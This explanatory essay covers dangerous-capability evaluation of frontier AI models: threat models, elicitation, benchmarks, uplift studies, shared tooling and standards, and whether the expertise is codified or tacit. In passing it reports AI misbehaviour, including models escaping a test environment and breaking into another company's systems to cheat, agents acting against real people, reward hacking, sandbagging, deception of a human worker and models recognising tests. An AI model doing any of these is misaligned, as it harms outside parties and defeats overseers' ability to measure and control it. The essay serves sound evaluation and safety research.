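# Dangerous-capability evaluation as the most codifiable part of AI safety knowledge

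## What dangerous-capability evaluation is and what it means to codify it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or autonomous action, such as a model copying itself onto new computers or taking over the work of AI researchers. Developers, government institutes and independent organisations run them on developers' most advanced models. The results inform decisions about how closely to guard a model and whether to release it.

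Dangerous-capability evaluation has more written procedure behind it than any other part of AI safety. There are published test sets, shared software, company policies that refer to test results and, more recently, official guidance. People in the field disagree about how much of the expertise this material captures. It may be the beginning of an ordinary technical expertise that a newcomer could learn from documents and an examiner could certify. Or it may cover the easier part, while the outcome still depends on the judgement of a fairly small number of experienced people.

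### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test its propensity to use its abilities for harm. It defines extreme harm as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable shock to the political order. It lists nine capabilities worth testing, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, long-horizon planning and the ability to tell a test from real use. Its rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it had harmful aims of its own. Capability evaluators therefore assume harmful intent and test only whether the model is able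 to cause the harm.

This takes effort in practice because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal can hide an ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, encountered this problem in its early work on agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act on a computer. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a manual fix. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, a human overseer replaced the sentence with one announcing a plan for the task, and the model continued from there. One run needed ten such edits, about 6% of the agent's actions.

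Tendencies need their own tests because capability scores predict them poorly. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' propensity scores with their ratings on LMArena, a popular measure of general language ability, and found the two largely unrelated. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, had a very high rating but a much lower propensity score than most of the models rated above it. Tendencies are also harder to put on a scale. Standard models of capability compare a system's ability with a task's difficulty. Nothing equally simple existed for propensities, so *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposed a mathematical model for them. This difficulty may partly explain why capability testing has gone further towards fixed methods.

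Safeguard tests measure how well a developer's protections hold when people try to get around them. The testing firm Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a 5.7% chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The same page reports behaviour separately, and says that agents running on the model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. Neither number measures how much the model could help with chemistry without its safeguards.

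These categories are harder to separate in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, treats the episode as a case of dangerous capability and misalignment occurring together. OpenAI's test of the models' capability also produced evidence about their tendencies.

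Dangerous-capability evaluations can use tasks that look the same as those in ordinary performance tests, but they need an argument connecting the tasks to a harm. METR's 2023 tasks included listing the ten most-read BBC news articles of the day and counting the dogs in a picture. These tasks are harmless in themselves, but METR argued that an agent able to survive on its own in the world would need to find information, use unfamiliar tools and get round obstacles, so an agent that failed at such tasks was some way from that ability. An impressive skill is also not necessarily dangerous. On the CSIS definition, a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, which depends on who is using it. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does not provide the centrifuges, and lacking them is a much greater obstacle for an amateur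 than for a state that already has some.

### From threat model to decision

To connect a task to a harm, an evaluator starts with a threat model, which describes an actor, the actor's goal, and the steps and obstacles on the way to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its member developers' practices in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). It gives the example of novices attempting a biological attack, for whom hands-on laboratory skill may be a bottleneck. The evaluator then designs a task to represent that bottleneck, such as having the model guide a beginner through laboratory work.

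The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. For longer tasks, this includes building a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Then a program may check the output against an answer key, an expert may grade it with a marking scheme, or another language model, called an LLM judge, may score it. The evaluator compares the score with a threshold to inform a decision.

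A numerical evaluation score usually has to be compared with a threshold written in words. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), defines its "High" level for biology and chemistry as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", relative to the tools available in 2021, that enables novices to create known threats. The company commits not to deploy a model at that level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. No percentage on a virology quiz translates directly into "meaningful", so someone has to argue whether a given score meets the threshold.

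The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways of making that argument. The one that takes the fewest resources is to compare a new model with one the developer has already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model removes an obstacle that experts consider decisive. In a threat simulation, people work through a long stretch of the scenario, some with the model and some without. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), about a model for programming, uses the comparative approach. On its virology test, human experts scored 22.0% and gpt-oss-120b, an open model, scored 40.7%. Code World Model scored about the same as the experts and below the best open models. This supports a claim that the new model adds little to what is already available, even though it matches the experts, because anyone can download models that score higher.

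METR's 2023 evaluation used a different inference. Kinniment and colleagues were worried about agents that could acquire resources and spread copies of themselves, so they chose twelve tasks that they considered easier than this. An agent with that ability should complete most or all of the twelve. The agents they tested completed only the easiest tasks, so those agents were far from having it. This inference is sound, but it applies only to the particular agents tested. Kinniment and colleagues warned that better software or further training could produce a more capable agent from the same model. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a determined user could draw out. As long as the size of that gap is unknown, a low score is weak reassurance.

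### The kinds of test and who runs them

Question sets are the quickest tests to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has two private sets, in biology and chemistry, each with over 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives expert baselines of 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, mostly from people with doctorates. Models first passed the biology baseline in early 2024. A question set with a fixed scoring method is one form of benchmark. Benchmarks become less useful through saturation, when leading models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them or rules out dangerous capabilities.

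An agent task gives the model tools and a goal and leaves it to work. Even a simple one, such as the BBC task, can need a lot of documentation. METR's specifications included instructions for the model, for setting up the computer, and for a human who might have to step in, as well as criteria for success. On the BBC task, any correct title from the BBC News homepage earned "partially completed".

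In expert probing, often called red-teaming, a specialist questions the model without a fixed script, following up on weak answers and changing approach when something interesting turns up. For example, a chemist might describe a harmless reaction that failed in the lab and see whether the model's advice still makes sense after five or six rounds of questions.

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without help from a model. In one that AISI reported, people without a scientific background wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using the internet alone, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The difference in success rates is smaller than 4.7 times. If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, a little over half of the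 model group would have.

Developers do much of this testing themselves and have the deepest access to their own models. Shevlane and colleagues thought there was no substitute for developers' own testing, though they also wanted outside researchers and independent auditors involved. In government, the UK institute has worked on more than 30 frontier systems. Third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop, include Gray Swan and METR. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Those companies have also supplied the access and model usage its research needs, so its independence is limited.

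Running the tests has itself become hazardous. The UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in 2026 after agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most evaluation could resume, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of runs.

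### Origins and present use

The practice dates from 2023. Before releasing GPT-4 that March, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that in preliminary experiments the centre found the model ineffective at replicating itself autonomously. The public mostly remembers that GPT-4 "hired a human" through the website TaskRabbit and deceived the worker. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a human experimenter had heavily engineered the episode by suggesting and carrying out actions. Even the field's best-known result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the tester did. Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, published their proposal in May 2023. The UK institute began testing that November. The United States announced its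 own institute the same month, and Japan and South Korea followed in 2024.

Company policies attached consequences to evaluation results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied capability levels to required protections. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The policies vary. When METR compared the twelve in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds and seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing.

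In the original design, a test result that crossed a threshold triggered a safeguard. That link has since loosened, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centres on periodic risk reports, with provision for external review. METR reviewed the August 2026 report's section on automated AI research, with access to a private version and much unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

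Days later Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress had been met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported from the company's securities filing that it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The document accompanying its newest model, dated a day earlier, stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible, but Anthropic used a forecast to decide a question that the early policies had meant to be decided by a test. Tests may well play a smaller role in this area from now on, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

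### Codified knowledge, tacit knowledge and four tests

Knowledge is codified when someone has written it down well enough for a trained stranger to apply it. Tacit knowledge is skill that documents do not fully capture and people pass on through practice and contact. Reading X-rays involves both. A textbook can list the signs of a fracture, but trainees still spend years beside experienced radiologists.

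METR's 2023 tasks also mixed codified rules with human judgment. The rule for partial success on the BBC task is codified, since anyone can apply it. In another task, the agent tried to obtain a consenting student's university password through a deceptive email. The overseer intercepted the messages and replied as the student. Written instructions guided the replies, but the overseer still had to judge what a real student would have believed.

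The balance between the two affects who gets to do the work. Sociologists of the professions use "jurisdiction" to mean an occupation's accepted claim that a kind of work belongs to it, as diagnosis does to physicians and company audits do to accountants. No occupation yet has a settled claim to dangerous-capability evaluation. Machine-learning engineers, biologists, security specialists and civil servants all take part. Written procedures could help one of these groups, or a new one, establish a claim, because candidates can be tested on the procedures. They could also let contractors or AI systems do the work without any such group.

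"Codified" therefore covers several things that can come apart, and four tests keep them separate.

1. Is the procedure written down?
2. Do different teams following it agree?
3. Can newcomers learn it?
4. Does it measure the danger?

A written procedure is of limited use if outsiders cannot read it, but this field has good reasons for secrecy that don't apply to accounting standards. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and Shevlane and colleagues warned that techniques for eliciting dangerous abilities could help attackers as well as testers. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but was not releasing it publicly.

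Two teams testing the same model might get different scores because one built a better harness. They might also accept the same evidence but disagree about whether it crosses a threshold, which is closer to what happened between Anthropic and METR. Better instructions for running tests would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

The existence of manuals does not show that newcomers can learn the work from them. Evidence that they can would be that people trained only on the manuals perform about as well as people who have spent a year or two on an experienced team, including on models or tasks the manuals do not cover.

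The last test is construct validity, or whether an evaluation measures what it is said to measure, and it is independent of the others. Phrenologists had manuals, charts and pupils, and some of them probably agreed about the bumps on a given head, but the bumps did not indicate character. In AI evaluation, non-experts with a model did much better at writing laboratory protocols, but CSIS also cites a 153-person trial in a working laboratory, using models from mid-2025, in which AI had no significant effect on completing the several stages of the work. Two teams could therefore run the protocol-writing test exactly as written and get the same score without learning whether a novice with the same model could do the laboratory work.

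## The case that evaluation is becoming a standard, teachable method

In 2023, a team that wanted to test a model for dangerous capabilities had to build most of its tools itself. A team starting today can download software and a couple of hundred ready-made tests, follow draft guidance from the US government, and use a template to write up the results. Its creators mostly present this material as provisional, but they think evaluation is becoming a method that organisations can share and newcomers can learn, and that its remaining problems resemble those other young sciences have faced.

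### Shared software

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, the software behind many of its evaluations, for anyone to use and modify. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that controls how the model works on them, and a scorer that marks the result. The solver might prompt the model once or run it as an agent with a command line and repeated attempts. Since the parts are separate, an evaluator can swap in a better agent without changing the dataset or the scorer. Inspect also logs each run, so a colleague who doubts a score can read what the model did.

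A companion library, Inspect Evals, contains over 200 ready-made tests. They cover coding, reasoning, general knowledge, agent tasks and more, so an evaluator still has to work out which tests are relevant to a particular harm.

Other organisations have replaced their own working software with Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its internal framework after a three-month trial. It said Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure environments for running agents. This account comes from AISI, which is promoting its own product. Still, Apollo's decision is better evidence than praise, because Apollo already had a framework and had to put work into switching.

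METR moved to Inspect too, from an earlier framework called Vivaria. METR estimates models' "time horizons", the length of task an agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human. New software could shift those estimates even if the models stayed the same. METR therefore announced the change, along with an expansion of its task set, and retested models under the new setup, roughly as a laboratory does when it replaces a weighing scale. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this approvingly.

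AISI's second release, the Engineering Playbook, covers the equipment around the tests. AISI says that every team attempting serious evaluation had been building this from scratch and rarely documenting it. The playbook has five layers:

- Evaluate: the framework for writing and scoring tests.
- Isolate: ways of containing a model during a test, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- Connect: the link to model providers, with records of what researchers send and controls on what they spend.
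- Run: the researcher's own computers, data and working environment.
- Scale: the computing needed to host the largest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

A beginner's mistake could do the most damage in the isolation layer, given that models broke out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026. AISI offers the whole set to organisations interested in "building their own AISI", and it showed the playbook to other governments' institutes in Seoul in July 2026, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. This is codification in a fairly literal sense, because AISI's engineers spent two years learning how to do the work and then wrote much of it down for outsiders.

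### Guidance from NIST and from industry

The main official guidance in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 30 January 2026 it published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, and suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short.

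The draft came from a centre within NIST that began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name probably follows from a September 2026 order by President Trump. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre's tasks include developing guidelines and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

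NIST AI 800-2 sets out three stages for an evaluation. A team that wants to know whether a new model can find security flaws in software, for example, first defines what it wants to measure and why, then chooses benchmarks that fit. Part of this is deciding whether average, best-case or worst-case performance matters. For a risk assessment it may well be the best case, since an attacker can keep the attempts that work and discard the rest.

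In the second stage the team designs a protocol, runs the tests, tracks the results and looks for bugs. The design principles can conflict. For example, using the same prompts for every model makes scores comparable, but a prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is. The team has to decide which matters more for its purpose and document the settings.

The third stage is analysis and reporting. NIST asks evaluators to estimate the uncertainty in their scores, which arises because the model's answers vary between attempts and because a different selection of questions would have produced a different result. In the simplest case, with *n* questions and *K* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is about (*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*. Here *B* reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for that model, and *W* reflects the randomness of its answers to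 any one question. More attempts per question reduce the contribution of *W*, but only more questions reduce that of *B*. On a test with 100 questions and one attempt at each, a score of 60% has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points either way, so a rival model's lead with 66% could easily be due to chance. NIST has since published more elaborate statistical models for estimating this uncertainty in NIST AI 800-3.

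Evaluators should then share enough detail for others to check their work, including results on individual questions where possible, and limit their claims to what the test supports. NIST also describes releasing transcripts of the model's work as an emerging practice.

Researchers at Princeton University reviewed these practices one by one in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They called the structure well designed but wanted more on reliability. In their study of 14 leading models, which ran each task five times, agents often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this variation, which also matters for dangerous capabilities. Suppose two agents each succeed 30% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 30% of tasks, so retrying doesn't help it. The other has an independent 30% chance on every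 attempt, so five attempts at a task give it an 83% chance of at least one success. The second agent may be much more useful to an attacker who can tolerate a few failures.

Comments on NIST AI 800-2 closed on 31 March, but it still appears to be a draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), July guidance from a network of ten governments' institutes, builds on it and links to the January text. NIST has also extended its guidance to other kinds of evaluation. In August it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments for their own needs. In November it opened a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February 2027. That draft matters for the optimistic case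 because uplift studies involve human participants and are harder to standardise than question sets.

CAISSI is also helping to produce tests. It worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models and that the best answered around 67% of the questions correctly. Scale's head of policy said the company could "easily go build this over and over again across any domains" the government cares about. He has a product to sell, but if he is right, making new tests, as well as running them, is becoming routine. He left the analysis of the results and the decisions that follow to the government.

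Industry guidance gives more detail on when to run each test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests an order for its three kinds of assessment. A developer first compares the new model with an earlier one, moves on to a bottleneck assessment if the comparison doesn't settle the matter, and simulates the threat if no bottleneck remains. The Forum allows departures from this order and notes that developers may run several kinds of test at once. It also recommends some separation between the people who test a model and the people who build it.

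Frontier Model Forum's earlier *Issue Brief* gives more basic advice. It recommends trying several wordings of a prompt, because small changes can produce large differences in scores. To estimate how much new risk a model creates, it recommends measuring what the model adds to an ordinary web search. The brief calls the measurement science of AI safety "still relatively immature". NIST's draft and the Forum's later report are considerably more specific, so written guidance, at least, has progressed.

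### What an evaluator has to disclose

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, begins with what an evaluator is trying to show, which might be whether a model can do something at all, how well its safeguards hold up, or how it compares with other models. Each calls for a different setup. Suppose two models fail a hacking task in the same simple harness. The evaluator can report that neither did better than the other under those conditions, but can't conclude that neither is able to hack. OpenAI says that conclusion requires the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably use. If performance is still improving with more compute, the evaluator should report the result as a lower bound.

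OpenAI wants reports to disclose six things, subject to security and confidentiality:

1. The claim under test.
2. What the tasks contain.
3. The exact system tested, including its tools, harness and safeguards.
4. The budget in time, attempts and computing.
5. How the evaluators drew out the model's abilities.
6. How they checked that the result was valid.

For the last item, it names five hazards. Reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut) and contamination (having already seen the answers or being able to look them up) make a model look more capable than it is. Refusals, broken tasks and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) can make it look less capable.

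METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows how much these checks can matter. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and when METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Readers who have both figures can judge for themselves which is more useful, since a model that cheats its way around an obstacle in a test might also find a way around one in the real world.

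The playbook comes from OpenAI, whose own models are under test, and some of its advice serves the company's interests. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own agent software. This is reasonable because many users will work with the models that way and a bare interface could understate their abilities, but it also gives OpenAI some say over the software used to test its models. Separately, OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn standards into criteria that outside assessors can check, as OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains.

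McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed a more detailed standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, the *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting checklist, in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They designed it for developers writing reports and for outsiders grading them.

A developer might report only that its model scored 41% on a virology test and is therefore safe to release. Under STREAM, the developer would also explain which threat the test relates to and what score, if any, would rule the dangerous capability in or out. It would give the number of questions, an example question with a response, and the marking method. If an LLM judge did the marking, the developer would say whether anyone had compared its marks with a human's. It would also report the model version, the safeguards active during the test, the techniques used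 to draw out the model's abilities, the number of runs, and the uncertainty in the results. If the developer compared the model with human experts, it would describe who they were, how it recruited them, and how well they did. A virologist at another institution could then judge whether 41% is reassuring.

Reports can easily omit these details. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it changed a published laboratory benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but readers can't follow the changes without good documentation. Where details would help an attacker, they recommend that the developer leave them out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then contributes a statement to the report.

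STREAM's final category is the most relevant to judgement. The developer has to connect its overall conclusion to the evidence, say what would have shown that conclusion to be wrong, and state whether it registered those conditions in advance. It also has to report how much time the team had to interpret the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements about what they meant. These requirements let others criticise the reasoning, but they don't tell the developer how to reach the right conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a thorough report on a bad test could get full marks.

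The European Union has gone further and set requirements for the evaluations themselves. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is sound for the test itself, for example that the model failed because it lacked the skill and not because somebody forgot to include a file. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions, and reproducibility means that others can repeat the evaluation and get the same result.

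OpenAI's list of five hazards helps evaluators check internal validity, because most of the hazards threaten it. A report that follows STREAM would include much of the information another team needs to repeat the test. External validity is harder to put in a checklist because it requires evidence about the world outside the test.

Documents from different countries and organisations give similar advice, but much of this agreement comes from the same small community. It is therefore weaker evidence that the field has found the right method than independent agreement would be. The international network built on NIST's draft, and ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* describes the Canadian government's principles as consistent with both. Staff from METR and GovAI helped to write STREAM. The agreement does show that the people doing this work now have a common vocabulary, which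 is useful.

### Teaching newcomers

AISI wrote the Engineering Playbook so that even a single researcher running a first evaluation could use it. It explains each layer and links to open code where that exists, so a beginner can start with Inspect and move on to supercomputers later. STREAM is also partly teaching material, since it includes model answers for its criteria and a three-page template.

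Evaluation is also taught in courses such as ARENA, a London programme that trains programmers for technical work in AI safety. ARENA publishes its exercises free online, including a unit on evaluations. Students design a test from a threat model, use language models to help write multiple-choice questions, run the questions in Inspect, and build simple agents. The unit covers much of what a junior evaluator does, and a competent programmer can work through it without knowing anyone in the field.

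The material teaches people to build, run and write up tests, but not subjects such as virology. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to consult subject experts throughout an evaluation, from its design to the interpretation of its results. The teachable method therefore most plausibly relies on teams in which some people have learned evaluation and others understand the threat. Medical research already divides work this way. Statisticians can learn to help run good cancer trials without learning to treat cancer.

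### The argument from other measurement sciences

NIST says many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. It proposes to fix this with metrology, the science of measurement. When each team uses its own vocabulary and private tests and software, outsiders can't tell whether two scores differ because the models differ, because the tests differ or because somebody made a mistake. If teams share their vocabulary, tests and software, they can rule out some of these explanations.

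McCaslin and colleagues compare their checklist with CONSORT, the reporting guidelines for clinical trials. Researchers following CONSORT state, among other things, how they assigned patients to treatments and how many dropped out. These details make it easier for readers to see when a trial is bad, though reporting them doesn't make the trial itself any better.

Something similar already happens in AI evaluation. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in a public benchmark of customer-service tasks. Agents that had confidently given right answers were losing marks and therefore looked overconfident. When the researchers used a verified subset of the tasks, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. The researchers could find the errors because they had access to the tasks and the answer key.

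This argument allows that evaluation will still require judgement and that experienced evaluators will make better choices than beginners, as experienced accountants do. It requires only that evaluators write down their choices in a form others can challenge, and that the method improves as a result. That is much easier to defend than the claim that judgement will disappear, and I think it is the strongest claim this side can make.

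Several premises of this case still need evidence, including the premise that people who learn from the documents can do the work. Apollo and METR's switch to Inspect shows that experts find the software convenient, but it doesn't establish this premise, because both organizations already had experienced evaluators.

Another premise is that a shared test remains valid once everyone knows it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a standard emissions test because the company had programmed them to recognise the test and run more cleanly during it. An AI developer could train a model towards a well-known benchmark, deliberately or not, and the model might itself recognise the test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing some questions and hiding the rest. This helps, but it stops outsiders from inspecting the whole test, which was supposed to be the advantage of sharing it.

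The comparison with metrology also depends on having a reference to check the instruments against. A laboratory that measures cholesterol can buy a blood sample from NIST with a certified cholesterol level and test it to find out how far off its equipment is. Nobody can supply an AI model whose ability to help a novice make a weapon has been certified. Two teams that test the same model with Inspect can probably work out why their scores differ, but without such a reference they cannot determine which score is closer to the truth.

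## The case that the written method misses what matters

When two teams get different scores from the same model and have no certified model to check the scores against, people will probably trust the more experienced team. This suggests one objection to the written method, that an evaluator's decisive skill is tacit. A beginner could follow every published procedure correctly and still fail to draw out what a model can do. The other objection is that even a very skilled team may be running a test whose result has little to do with danger.

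These objections call for different remedies. If the problem is tacit skill, beginners should train beside experienced evaluators, but if the test measures the wrong thing, that training would only make them better at running it.

### Skill that is hard to write down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gave the example of cyclists, who can keep their balance without knowing how they do it, or with a completely wrong idea of how. He thought the same was true of medical diagnosis. Students can learn the symptoms of diseases from a textbook, but he considered this knowledge useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside. He accepted that studying a skilled person's movements could identify parts of a skill and help with training, but he thought the learner would still have to discover how to put the parts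 together.

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five in North America. Plenty had been published about the laser, but nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on people from one.

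Even visits sometimes failed, because the successful laboratories didn't fully understand their own lasers. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice couldn't overcome the difficulties. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked. Another British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

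Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. The groups were competing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove their achievement but too little for a rival to repeat it. AI evaluators also hold back details, often for security reasons. If those details are the main thing outsiders lack, evaluators could solve much of the problem by sharing them in writing with people they trust.

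Collins's later study of sapphire, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), is closer to AI evaluation because it concerned a measurement. A team in Moscow had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals had a quality factor of up to 400 million, meaning their vibrations die away very slowly. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

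The Glasgow group passed 100 million that June, after spending a week in Moscow and twice hosting a member of the Russian team. They had learned, among other things, how much grease to put on the thread that held the crystal. Their visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. They had also learned to be more patient, because he would go on making tiny changes for days before he believed a figure that they would previously have been tempted to accept after several matching runs in a morning.

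Agreement between teams does not prove that a test works. The Western groups all got low readings, probably in part because they all lacked the same skills. Evaluators who use the same software and standard prompts could likewise agree that a model lacks an ability partly because they share the same gaps in skill.

### Whether evaluators still consider their work an art

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) described AI evaluation as "much more an art than a science". Its main evidence was that trivial changes to a prompt could alter a model's score. For example, changing the answer labels from (A) to (1) could shift accuracy by about five percentage points.

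Apollo complained that the field was immature but didn't conclude that evaluation would always be an art, so its diagnosis is more hopeful than Polanyi's. It compared the field with early aviation, when pioneers were mostly trying to get planes to fly reliably, and wanted it to develop agreed practices and eventually standards that laws could rely on. It also wrote *A Starter Guide For Evals* for newcomers. In *An Opinionated Evals Reading List*, its evaluations team said that people could make a lot of progress by tinkering, with little attention to the literature, but that other people's papers had saved the team many months.

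Apollo Research's view has since changed in part. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) says that outside testing before release has largely become standard practice, whereas two years earlier it was unclear whether it would catch on. This claim is about how common the testing is, not how rigorous. Apollo also considers tests of the finished model insufficient for detecting scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. It wants outsiders to examine the training process too, but acknowledges that developers have little reason to give access to people without the expertise, and that people can't acquire the expertise without access.

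By September 2026, Apollo Research was calling for evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It argued that tests of finished models could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. The arrangement would also give evaluators the kind of daily contact that helped the Glasgow physicists.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, was similarly cautious. It called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluators to certify a system as safe. The institute still thought testing was worthwhile because it could check companies' claims and help them improve their safeguards. It has since published the Engineering Playbook for other organisations, but it could help others run tests and still doubt that any test can certify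 a model, so it is unclear whether its view has changed.

### Whether the skill can be packaged

People who favour standards can find support in Collins's own work, which describes several ways tacit knowledge becomes routine. Scientists explain a detail once they realise that others don't know it, and research reveals which details matter. A skill can also spread by personal contact until most people in a field have it, or somebody may build equipment that makes the skill unnecessary. By the time Collins published his laser study, two or three companies were selling TEA lasers. Inspect may do something similar for evaluation by giving beginners an agent that experienced engineers have already debugged.

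Some of what looks like tacit skill may also be a lack of standards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that without technical standards, outside assessors can design and analyse their tests inconsistently. Teams that tried to reproduce each other's scores would probably discover some of their unwritten habits. *Replication after Collins*, an ethnography of psychologists who repeat earlier studies, describes how this work makes them reflect on the role of skill and experience.

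But evaluators have less time than the physicists did. A laser builder could work on the same design for years, while evaluators get new models every few months, and what they learned about getting good work out of the last model may not apply to the next. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that fast development and the cost of computing were putting pressure on evaluators just as models' capabilities became harder to measure. Even if the manuals improved every year, they could still be out of date for the models that matter most.

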